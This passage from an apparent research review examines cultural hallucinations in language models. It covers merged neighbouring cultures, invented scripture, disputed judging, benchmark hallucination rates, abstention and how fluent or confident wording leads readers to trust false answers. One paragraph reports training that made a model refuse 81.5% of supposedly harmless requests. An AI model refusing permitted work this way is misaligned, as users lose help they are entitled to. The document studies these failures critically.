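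These kinds of error can overlap. One story set in Kolkata called the decorative art at a wedding *rangoli*, a term used across India, instead of the Bengali *alpana*, which could count as borrowing or merging. Some South Indian families do drink filter coffee every morning, so a stereotype like this becomes a hallucination only when a model presents it as generally true.

It is hard to measure with multiple-choice tests whether models merge neighbouring cultures. Uzor and colleagues told models to answer as someone from Imo or from Ebonyi, two Igbo states with different dialects, and accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. But the correct option was the same for both states, so a model could score well without having learned any difference between them. An editorial in The Eastern Door, a newspaper in the Mohawk community of Kahnawake, goes further and accuses AI of homogenising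 Indigenous cultures. This is an opinion from inside an affected community, and nobody seems to have tested it with speakers from several neighbouring nations.

### Errors that are especially sensitive

A small cultural error can do disproportionate harm. Muslims regard the Qur'an as the word of God, so a model that invents a verse falsely attributes words to God. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, consider this worse than ordinary hallucination. Scholars judge a Hadith partly by the chain of people who passed it on, so a genuine saying with an invented chain can mislead people about its authority. IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* announces a 2026 competition that checks the chain and the claimed source separately from the wording.

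A true answer about restricted knowledge can do more harm than a false one. *A tool is not neutral*, a teaching blog, cites an educational principle of First Peoples in Canada that not all knowledge is for everyone to share. A model that accurately describes a restricted ceremony has not hallucinated, and it would get full marks on an accuracy test. The test would also have to store the correct answers, which would expose the knowledge further. Researchers could instead ask a community which subjects are closed and check only whether a model declines to answer questions about them.

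Other answers are correct for some members of a community and wrong for others. Muslims wash in a set way before prayer, but schools of Islamic law disagree about what makes it necessary to wash again. The Shafi'i school requires it after touching the skin of an unrelated person of the opposite sex, and the Hanafi school does not. A model that presents either position as "the Islamic rule" without naming the school misinforms followers of the other, even if it quotes its source accurately.

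### Who may judge an answer

Researchers have to decide what to do when insiders disagree, and their choice affects the error rates they publish. In BLEnD's multiple-choice questions, the answer with the most votes from five people counts as correct. Suppose 60% of a region's people would give one answer and 40% another. A majority of five people picked at random would give the less common answer about 32% of the time, and a model that chose the more common one would then be marked wrong.

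Uzor and colleagues changed or dropped questions that native speakers could not agree on, and told question writers to avoid customs that vary by region. This makes the marking fairer, but it leaves out many of the topics where a model is most likely to treat one town's practice as everyone's.

Only one person read each story in *TALES*, so the 88% figure includes personal opinions. One participant in the earlier discussions called a camel ride into the desert outside Jodhpur a factual error, saying there was no desert there. Others might disagree, since people often call Jodhpur the gateway to the Thar desert. When two people checked the same direct questions, they agreed 82% of the time on whether the listed answer was correct, but only 68.5% of the time on whether the question had a single answer.

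Even experts can disagree about religious texts. In another part of IslamicEval, three specialists judged whether passages from the Qur'an or the Hadith answered a question. Their agreement was 0.28 for the Qur'an and 0.24 for the Hadith, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They were judging relevance, which is more open to interpretation than wording.

Whether a quotation from scripture counts as correct depends on which texts the judges accept. Muslims recognise several traditional readings of the Qur'an, which differ in small ways. In the opening chapter, one common reading calls God the "master" of the Day of Judgement and another the "king". A checker with only one reading could mark the other as an error. The six Hadith collections that Mubarak and colleagues used are Sunni, so a correct quotation from *al-Kafi*, a major Shia collection, might also be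 marked false.

Using another language model as the judge would save time, but its scores can differ from a human's. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the other seven models' answers. Gemini agreed closely with the linguist on the quality of the language, but its average score for factual accuracy was 0.57 out of 2, compared with the linguist's 0.05. Without a second human judge, it's impossible to tell how much of that gap came from the linguist marking too harshly. However, Gemini itself had explained only 26% of the same matters fully correctly, so its scores for factual accuracy are unreliable.

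Who should check a model's claim depends on the kind of claim. Anyone can check a quotation against a text that the community concerned has chosen. To check a supposed Cree word, researchers need speakers from more than one dialect area, because one instructor may not know a term that people use elsewhere. For a custom, they need several people who practise it, from different places and generations, and should keep the minority answers.

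They could then count an answer as a hallucination if no group of insiders accepts it, or if it presents one group's practice as everyone's. In one story in *TALES*, GPT-4 called filter coffee a staple in every South Indian household. That claim would count as a hallucination under this rule, but a story about one family that drinks filter coffee would not.

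## Hallucination rates and the difficulty of the question

A question about a custom can be trivial for the people who practise it and still lead a model to hallucinate. This is partly because a question can be difficult in three ways: most people get it wrong, it asks for a fact that is rare in the training data, or it requires reasoning, such as calculating or noticing that a premise is impossible.

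One question in *HalluScore*, the Arabic benchmark, asks for the Bahraini name for a medium-sized Shaari fish. The name is rare in text, but the question needs no reasoning, and a Bahraini fishmonger would find it easy. Another question asks for three consecutive whole numbers that add up to 96, which takes reasoning but no rare fact. A third asks whether it is valid to fast on the 10th of Muharram if that day coincides with Eid. Most Muslims would notice at once that the two can never coincide in the Islamic calendar, but some models simply answered yes or no.

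### Hard for people

Some questions that people find easy are hard for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared people and models on word puzzles. More than 80% of people found words such as "data", "toon" and "papa", but the models missed them more than 92% of the time. These words are common, so rarity in the training data probably doesn't explain the misses.

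Models are also poor at estimating what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's difficulty estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the real difficulty for students, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates matched each other more closely than they matched the students' results. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found a similar mismatch in marking short answers, where disagreement between human markers did not predict which answers models would mark badly.

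In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied how models' errors change with how difficult people find a task. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They asked each question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers, which a program sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

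"Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" uses a difficulty scale from 0 to 100, based on how many people out of 100 volunteers expected to fail each question. Unscrambling "efe" had a difficulty of 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 had a difficulty of 35. Naming the largest city within 98 km of Altea, a town in Spain, had a difficulty of 93, although someone from Altea would presumably find it much easier. For the geography questions, the rating also measured how little known the city was, so those results can't separate the effect of a question's difficulty for people from the effect of the city's obscurity.

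The models were less accurate on questions that people found harder, but they were unreliable at almost every level of difficulty. An exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions in any of the five tasks. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

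The newer models in each family also gave wrong answers where older ones had avoided the question. Zhou and colleagues measured this tendency as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong and avoidant answers, which is nearly the same as the "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience. This share rose sharply after developers trained models to follow instructions, and avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4.

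The older models avoided far more questions than the newer ones, but much of their avoidance consisted of text that did not answer the question at all, so it does not mean they were better at recognising which questions they could not answer. When the newer models avoided a question, they were more likely to say that they did not know. As the questions got harder, wrong answers usually increased faster than avoidant ones.

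In a separate test, volunteers recruited online judged whether the models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognised as difficult. The only wrong answers they rarely accepted were to easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can check by comparing letters. Most of the volunteers were not experts, so the test does not show how well members of a community would check claims about their own customs.

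All of these models are long out of date. In the Universitat Politècnica de València press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the researchers said that the problems persisted in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As evidence, Zhou and colleagues published dozens of examples, which they described as anecdotal. These examples show that such errors still occurred, but not how often.

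### Arabic culture and reasoning

Alansari and Luqman labelled each *HalluScore* question by whether it was about Arab culture, required reasoning, concerned history before 1999, or contained a trap. A question could have several labels. People then judged the answers of 17 models. The table gives factual hallucinations as a share of all answers in each category. The column for non-cultural questions is calculated from the published figures.

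| Model | All questions | Cultural | Non-cultural | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 33.4% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33.0% | 45.5% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 47.1% | 37.8% | 43.2% |
| Grok 4 | 65.4% | 79.2% | 57.2% | 62.7% |
| o3 | 80.0% | 86.4% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Allam | 68.7% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Fanar | 79.3% | 84.1% | 76.5% | 80.9% |
| Jais | 80.4% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 80.9% |
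| Noon | 85.0% | 88.6% | 82.9% | 89.1% |

GPT-5 had the lowest overall hallucination rate of the 17 models, followed by Claude Opus 4. Both did considerably worse on cultural questions than on the rest. GPT-5's gap of 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, is too large to be due to chance in which questions were included.

The last four models in the table were built for Arabic, and their cultural gaps were smaller. Allam's was less than a point. High overall rates, which leave little room for an increase on cultural questions, don't fully explain the smaller gaps. Jais and OpenAI's o3 both hallucinated on about 80% of all questions, but o3's rate was 10 points higher on cultural questions than on others, while Jais's was 7 points lower.

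Arabic training may therefore have given Jais some relative advantage on culture. But a small gap can also come from doing badly on everything else. The four Arabic models are small, with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, and they had particular trouble with calculations, misconceptions and pseudoscience. Jais hallucinated on 91% of the questions that contained a trap. For a user with a question about Arab culture, the hallucination rate on cultural questions matters more than the gap, and GPT-5's rate was less than half of Allam's.

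GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 hallucinated less on reasoning questions than on the benchmark as a whole, whereas Allam and Jais hallucinated at almost the same rate on both. The reasoning questions include 37 calculations, none of them about culture, so the stronger models' advantage may be partly because the questions contained all the information needed to answer them.

Models that reason at length before answering did not consistently hallucinate less than their ordinary versions. The reasoning version of Grok 4 had a hallucination rate 20 points lower than ordinary Grok 4 on reasoning questions, but only 10 points lower on cultural ones. The rate for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was 4 points higher than for its ordinary model, V3, on both kinds of question. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, but the results give little reason to expect longer reasoning to supply a missing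 fact about a custom.

### What the cultural gap in Arabic leaves open

Alansari and Luqman kept or wrote questions that were likely to trigger hallucinations, so these rates do not reflect everyday use. If GPT-5 had made no mistakes on the 826 questions they discarded and hallucinated on a quarter of the 327 they kept, its rate on the original set would have been about 7%.

The selection could also have widened or narrowed the cultural gap. After seeing that historical and cultural terms often caused hallucinations, the researchers wrote some of the 500 additional questions around such terms to provoke more. They did the same with false premises and misleading numbers, so it is unclear which group of questions was harder.

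Of the 308 cultural questions, 128 (42%) contained a trap, compared with 45% of the others. Traps could therefore explain the gap in hallucination rates only if they were more effective in cultural questions.

A more obvious complication is that 49% of the cultural questions were historical, compared with 17% of the others. This can explain only a small part of the gap in GPT-5's error rates, which were 33% on cultural questions and 20% on the rest. If its errors had depended only on whether a question was historical, the rates would have been about 26% and 24%.

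The rarity of the facts could explain much more of the models' poor performance on Arab culture. One question asks what Gulf pearl divers called the payment they received in the middle of the diving season, a term that probably appears in very few texts. The benchmark does not measure how often each fact appears in training data, so it cannot show whether models do worse on Arab culture as such or on obscure facts of any kind.

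Alansari and Luqman measured how far pairs of models hallucinated on the same questions by dividing the number that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. GPT-5's overlap with most models was below 35%, which they took as a sign that its mistakes were more distinct. This does not establish that unusual questions are difficult for GPT-5, because a low overlap can also result from a difference in how many questions the two models got wrong. GPT-5 hallucinated on only 208 questions and Jais on 665, so their overlap would have been 31% even if Jais had hallucinated on every question that GPT-5 did.

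Some answers were mostly right but included an invented detail. These partial hallucinations probably made up 0–4% of answers. The published table seems to give 0.00–0.04%, but those figures are probably proportions, since 0.04% of 827 answers is less than one answer. The rate was about 3% for Claude Opus 4, whose answers averaged 25 words, and about 1% for GPT-5, whose answers averaged 8 words. The prompt asked for short answers without extra details, so longer replies could well contain more of these errors.

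### Knowing the subject but not the details

A fact can be rare because its subject is obscure, or because few texts mention that detail of a well-known subject. *KGHaluBench* measures errors on both kinds of fact. Its software picks a random subject from Wikidata and prompts a model to write an overview of about 200 words that includes three specific facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children.

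The software first compares the answer with the subject's Wikipedia description. If they are too different, it counts the whole answer as a hallucination. Otherwise, it checks the three facts against Wikidata. The table shows results for some of the 25 models, each of which answered ten sets of 150 questions.

| Model | Abstained, share of all questions | Wrong about the subject, share of attempted answers | Details wrong or missing, share of those requested in the remaining answers |
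|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 11% | 29% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 8% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 10% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 44% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 60% | 52% |

Stronger models were much better at identifying the subject, but improved less on its details. The five models with 8 to 32 billion weights were wrong about the subject in 55% of attempted answers on average, compared with about 12% for the six large commercial models. The share of details that were wrong or missing fell from 52% to 27%. When the large commercial models identified the subject correctly, about 40% of their answers had exactly one wrong or missing detail. The 38.8% given earlier for Llama and Gemma is the share of questions on which they identified the subject correctly, so it overstates the accuracy of their answers.

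GPT-5 mini declined to answer half of the questions, but when it did answer and identified the subject correctly, 28% of the details were still wrong or missing. This is probably because a model abstains when it does not recognise a name, but answers when it recognises the name and lacks one of the facts. For example, it could correctly describe a festival as a harvest celebration and then invent the date.

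The rate for details somewhat overstates hallucination because the software counts omitted facts as wrong. The checks also make mistakes, matching human judgments 79% of the time on whether an answer described the right subject and 88% of the time on individual facts. The questions cover only what Wikidata contains, which leaves out much local knowledge.

### Wrong answers that look plausible

Rarity does not always predict which questions models get wrong. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, tried to predict this for four sets of questions, including trivia questions (TriviaQA) and Google searches (Natural Questions). A measure of popularity performed badly on all four. On average, slightly more models correctly answered the questions it rated as harder.

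This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models make more mistakes about less popular people. One possible explanation is that trivia and common searches include few very obscure subjects, so popularity makes little difference there.

Their own method worked better. A language model lists up to 20 wrong answers to a question and scores how plausible each one looks. After lowering the scores of popular answers, the method converts them into shares, p, that add up to 1. For N wrong answers,

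difficulty = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ N

The difficulty score is 1 if all the wrong answers look equally plausible, and close to 0 if one stands out. With four wrong answers, shares of 25% each give a score of 1, while shares of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% give about 0.31. Across the four sets of questions, the correlation between this score and the number of models that answered correctly was between −0.62 and −0.96. These correlations come from averages over large groups of questions, so the score is less reliable for any single question.

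The method could fail on the cultural questions that a model gets wrong with the most confidence. When asked for the second name of Haile Gebrselassie's daughter, a model that applies the European custom would rate "Gebrselassie" as far more plausible than any other wrong answer. The formula would then give the question a low difficulty, although the model is likely to get it wrong. Mozafari and colleagues did not design their method for this kind of question, and whether it would fail is untested.

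### Reasoning without rare facts

Researchers can study reasoning on its own by testing models in invented worlds, where there are no real-world facts to recall. *HalluWorld* (2026) includes tasks set in artificial grid worlds. On the 12 hardest combinations of task and format, the average hallucination rate was 17.1% for GPT-5.5, 31.1% for GPT-4o and 39.7% for GPT-4o mini.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 17.8% with extended thinking and 19.5% without it. As with *HalluScore*, the researchers picked these tasks because several models had hallucinated on them, so the rates are higher than for typical tasks. The results still show that a model can hallucinate even when no fact is missing from its training data.

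### Accuracy and abstention in newer models

Since the study by Zhou and colleagues, models have become far more accurate on hard questions, but not all of them have become more likely to abstain. The tests described earlier, which reward guessing, are one plausible reason.

Telling a model that it may abstain is not enough to prevent hallucination. In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues told each model to answer only if it was confident and said that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. The questions were meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, and only three of the 36 models tested at the launch in November 2025 scored higher. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions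 correctly and about 31% wrongly.

By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first on both this score and accuracy. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the website DeepLearning.AI, it ranked 15th for how rarely it gave a wrong answer when it could not give a correct one. It could still have given fewer wrong answers overall than models ranked above it, because this measure leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. For example, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest gives wrong answers to 24% of all questions. A model that knows 20% and guesses wrongly on 40% of the rest does better on this measure but gives wrong answers to 32% of all questions.

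Claude Mythos 5.1 showed a similar trade-off. It abstains less often than Mythos 5, but in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), the two models had about the same number of correct answers minus wrong ones. This implies that about half of Mythos 5.1's additional answers were wrong.

The results for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) show how a model can benefit from abstaining on obscure questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports its results on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's set of hard factual questions, and on ECLeKTic, the test in 12 languages about subjects that had a Wikipedia article in only one of them. Some figures in the table are calculated from the others.

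| | 100Q-Hard | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60.1% | 32.7% |
| Unsure | 12.9% | 55.2% |
| Incorrect | 27.0% | 12.1% |
| Incorrect, as a share of attempted answers | 31% | 27% |

The model knew far fewer of the answers on ECLeKTic, but it gave wrong answers to less than half as many of the questions because it was unsure much more often. When it answered, it was wrong about as often on both tests. By contrast, the older models rarely became more cautious quickly enough as questions got harder. The two tests differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that obscurity caused the extra caution, but the result shows that more obscure questions don't always lead to more false answers.

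Other newer models have made less progress. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models invent the names of software packages (collections of ready-made code). The best of five newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented 3.63% of the packages it mentioned, almost the same as the best model in a 2024 study (3.59%). GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, at 5.02%. However, it had the lowest share of responses with an invented package, at 2.15%, mainly because it refused 32% of the requests.

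A model that refuses more requests is not always better at recognising gaps in its knowledge. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the final stages of training raised the smaller model's refusal rate on supposedly harmless requests from 3.6% to 81.5%, although some of those requests were reasonable to refuse. Hallucination on short questions about real subjects did not improve, however. Hallucination rates ranged from 54% to 72% of all questions, while refusal rates were only 9–19%. The training had evidently made the model wary of requests that sounded dangerous, which does not help it recognise obscure questions it cannot answer.

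### Which kind of difficulty matters most for local culture

Hallucination generally increases with all three kinds of difficulty, but to different extents. Difficulty for humans is the least useful guide for local culture, because a question about a community's customs may be easy for its members but hard for most other people. Reasoning is becoming less of an obstacle for the strongest models, two of which hallucinated less on *HalluScore*'s reasoning questions than on the rest.

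Rarity is probably the most important of the three for questions about customs. It leaves a model without the fact, and the model cannot reliably work it out by reasoning unless the custom follows a rule it has learned. Whether the user then gets a false answer depends on whether the model abstains. A model that recognises a ritual's name but has learned little about the ritual may be especially risky, because it is less likely to abstain than if it had never seen the name.

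## Why fluent answers hide errors from readers

A model that has learned almost nothing about a ritual can still describe it in good English. It learns grammar and style from every sentence of its training data, while a fact about the ritual may appear there only once. The description looks the same whether it is true or invented, and a reader from outside the community has little else to judge it by.

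### Grammar comes before facts

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) distinguishes formal competence, "getting the form of language right", from functional competence, the ability to use language to achieve things in the world. A model needs both to describe a funeral custom correctly, but it may need only formal competence to sound convincing.

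Models learn to write fluently early in training. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), a model began to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens into training, but its scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning did not jump at that point. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OLMo 2, a model with published training stages. Within 25 billion tokens, the model scored above 80% at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, but it needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on questions about what a person with a mistaken belief will do. *Probing Across Time* (2021) found that RoBERTa, an older model, also learned grammar quickly and facts more slowly.

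These tests were in English. If each of the roughly 100,000 Amharic pages in the August 2026 crawl had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 100 million tokens. That model's prose became well formed at 50 to 130 times that amount. The comparison is rough, because developers have other sources of text and models carry over some skill from one language to another. But it suggests why a model could write perfect English about Ethiopia and still make mistakes in Amharic.

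Fluency also seems to depend less than knowledge on a model's size, though much of the measured difference may come from the tests used. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) tested 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion weights. Its figures imply that a tenfold increase in size added about 14 percentage points on recalled facts and 7 on language skills. But four of the five language tests have only two possible answers, so guessing would score nearly 50% overall. On a scale where guessing earned nothing, the gain in language skills would be about 13 points. The order in which models learn is better evidence that a model can be fluent without knowing the facts.

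### Invented Persian idioms

Proverbs show the difference clearly because they have a recognisable form and a fixed wording. According to a saying from the *Golestan* by the medieval poet Saadi, a teacher's strictness is better than a father's love. One model that Hosseini and colleagues tested for their Persian benchmark kept the comparison but changed the moral by replacing "strictness" with "beating".

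Errors like this led them to write 200 fake idioms and proverbs of four kinds:

- **Word perturbation** changes one word of a real saying. "The moon won't stay behind the clouds" becomes "The sun won't stay behind the clouds."
- **Semantic inversion** keeps the structure but reverses the sense, so that a foolish friend is better than a wise enemy instead of the other way round.
- **Structural mimicry** copies patterns common in Persian proverbs, such as contrasts and parallel halves, without using any particular saying.
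- **Cultural or historical fabrication** puts familiar rituals, occupations or historical figures into an invented saying.

People wrote the first two kinds. GPT-4o drafted the other two, and native speakers checked that none of the results were real. The researchers then asked six models about each fake twice, once whether it was fake and once whether it was real. In two other tasks of 200 items each, the models had to supply a Persian idiom for a given meaning or for an English idiom. The table gives hallucinations as a share of all answers.

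| Model | Accepted a fake when asked "Is it fake?" | Accepted a fake when asked "Is it real?" | Invented an idiom for a meaning | Invented an idiom when translating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 7.5% | 20.5% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 45% | 15% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 2.5% | 27% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 3.5% | 42% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.5% | 72% | 39.5% | 76% |
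| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 4.5% | 69.5% | 94% |

All six models are out of date. GPT-4.1 did best overall, but it found a suitable real idiom for only 60.5% of the meanings. The hallucination rates for translation are high partly because word-for-word translations also counted as hallucinations.

The first two columns would match if the models had recognised which sayings were fake. A tendency to answer "no" would explain the difference, since "no" accepts the fake in the first column and rejects it in the second. (The appendix swaps the names of the two questions, so the tendency may instead have been to answer "yes".) The detection task also included no real idioms, so a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Qwen's fairly low acceptance rates therefore do not prove that it can tell real sayings from fake ones, and it usually made up an idiom when it had to supply one itself.

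Models rejected altered words and fabricated cultural references more reliably than reversed meanings and imitated structures. Familiar names therefore misled them less than familiar patterns did. Sayings with an altered word also kept a familiar pattern, but the models may have learned the original wording well enough to notice the change.

Models were also unreliable at judging idioms. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to label the idioms that the six models had produced. GPT-4.1's labels matched the human labels on 58–76% of items, depending on the model and task, and Gemini's matched on 65–79%. GPT-4.1 often labelled an invented idiom as a real one with the wrong meaning.

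Hosseini and colleagues argue that hallucinations are hardest to detect when the output is fluent and culturally plausible, but their figures do not really support this. They cite the fact that two native speakers agreed on 94% of the idioms Qwen gave for set meanings, which were often clearly fake, but on fewer from the stronger models. However, the speakers agreed on 91.5% of GPT-4.1's idioms, the second-highest share among the six models. After a correction for chance agreement, GPT-4.1 had the highest score (0.84) and Qwen the lowest (0.58). The claim may still be true, but testing it requires readers who don't already know that they are looking for fakes.

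### Confidence, length and trust

Most experiments on readers' trust have varied how confident or how long an answer is, and nearly all used English. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that each of a model's answers to exam and trivia questions was correct. Announcing the study's journal publication, UC Irvine (2025) said that people generally overestimate the accuracy of such models.

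When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities ranked the correct answer higher 75–78% of the time. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful that their wording did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the answers. Participants trusted answers that began "I am sure" more than those that began "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. They ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

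When the researchers counted only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they had little knowledge of their own to rely on. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39%. Someone asking about an unfamiliar culture is probably in a similar position.

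Other experiments had similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation made people more likely to adopt both correct and incorrect answers, and less likely to ask a follow-up question. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) attached various signs of confidence to answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. People rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 on average and incorrect ones at 3.62, a difference of only about a sixth of the typical spread in ratings.

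Citations also increased people's trust in answers in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), though five citations had no more effect than one. People trusted random citations less than accurate ones, so some readers evidently noticed when a source did not fit. An invented reference to a book of Igbo proverbs would be harder to notice, because its title could fit the answer perfectly.

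In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese and gave them hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. Participants saw only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Separately, the researchers measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it worded an exam answer with certainty.

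| Language | People relied on a reply worded with certainty | GPT-4o was wrong when it expressed certainty | Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. This assumes that people rely on confident wording equally often whether the answer is right or wrong, and it combines results from two different sets of questions, so the ranking is more useful than the exact figures.

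In Japanese, GPT-4o used words of doubt in most of its replies, as Japanese speakers often do, but those speakers were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. If a model said "I think" about Igbo customs, Igbo readers would not necessarily be more careful, since that depends on how they interpret the phrase. Rathi and colleagues tested only languages with plenty of text and expect the risks may differ in others. They also had to instruct the models to express confidence or doubt, which models seldom do unprompted. Earlier research found that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

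### Fluency without a change in confidence

None of these experiments tested fluency itself, because "I am not sure that the answer is B" is as fluent as "I am sure that the answer is B", and a long explanation is no more grammatical than a short one. The best evidence on fluency comes from translation, where researchers can vary it separately from meaning.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor read four short Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish. Two of the translations were correct. The other two contained one of three kinds of error, depending on the visitor's group:

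- clumsy English that still pointed to the right picture, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase" for a stringed instrument in a display case;
- a change of meaning that still pointed to the right picture;
- a change of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture, such as "Write letters and signs of many languages" when the Spanish writer had stepped on them.

Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed all three. Fluent wording hid errors from those who knew some Spanish, who made up 78% of the sample. They noticed the clumsy English but not the changes of meaning, and they chose the wrong picture more often when a translation was misleading. They were no less confident in those choices.

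Visitors who knew no Spanish did not notice even the clumsy English, although native English speakers had noticed it in preliminary checks. So visible mistakes do not always warn people. This group had only 63 visitors, about 21 for each kind of error, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 2.81 after clumsy but harmless English, 2.90 after misleading translations and 3.00 after harmless changes of meaning. All the differences were small, and the first two averages did not differ significantly. Clumsy English put people off about as much as errors that had sent them to the wrong picture. In an earlier pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), users reacted more strongly to poor fluency than to wrong meaning.

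Readers can compare a translation with its original, which they can't do with a chatbot's answer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which is closer to ordinary chatbot use, evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. The effect of fluency alone remains unclear, because a plausible error is hard to spot even when it is badly written. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which experts receive the same analysis with the same planted error in more or less polished language. The researchers have not yet reported results.

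### Fluent English and clumsy local languages

If someone asks a chatbot in English why an Igbo family may bury a child without mourning rites, the answer will almost certainly be fluent. In a test by Uzor and colleagues, however, most such explanations were mainly hallucination. A reader who is not Igbo will find nothing suspicious in the language and cannot check the content from memory. Volunteers in a study by Zhou and colleagues often accepted wrong answers, and annotators for Obaid ul Islam and colleagues judged that about 40% of planted errors were likely to fool a reader.

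Errors may be easier to notice in Igbo, since roughly 30% of the Igbo answers in the same test broke down altogether. They can be far more obvious in smaller languages. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) tested models that received only an instruction. In medium-resource languages, 1.5–2.8% of the words they produced came from outside the target language. In Hitu, a small language of eastern Indonesia, 83.6% did, so a Hitu speaker would see that the text was unreliable.

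Sinha and colleagues note that models often write less fluently in languages with little training text. But in CAP, their dataset of questions about research papers, the main problem was factual errors in Bengali and poor fluency in Gujarati and Telugu. A Bengali reader would therefore often see no awkward wording to warn them of an error.

Clumsy wording may not help readers spot false answers either. The Malayalam answers in CAP were spread fairly evenly over the four combinations of fluent or clumsy and true or false, so a reader who distrusted every clumsy answer would have rejected about as many true ones as false ones. These answers came from two small models, so other models may behave differently, and a single annotator judged them all. Software is not yet a good substitute for the reader's suspicion, because the six hallucination detectors that Sinha and colleagues tried did poorly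 on CAP, even on fluent answers alone.

The reader also differs between the two situations. People who read Igbo or Hitu well are more likely to know the customs, and can reject a false account however well written it is. Learners, people who grew up away from the community, and anyone asking about a neighbouring town's practice are less able to do this. The buyers of the dubious Cree and Ojibwe books were presumably often learners, who could not recognise a made-up word.

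### Better language without better knowledge

Developers can improve a model's language without teaching it anything about local customs. In the Hitu experiment, supplying dictionary words with the instruction reduced the share of words from outside the language to about 6%. But a dictionary that includes the word for a wedding usually won't explain what happens at one.

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) made a model more fluent in Norwegian by training it on its own replies, scored by another model, instead of on machine-translated examples. Five native speakers preferred its language in 67.5% of comparisons with a model trained on the translations. Samuel and colleagues define fluency as independent of factual accuracy. The scoring took correctness into account, but this stage of training was not designed to teach the model about Norway.

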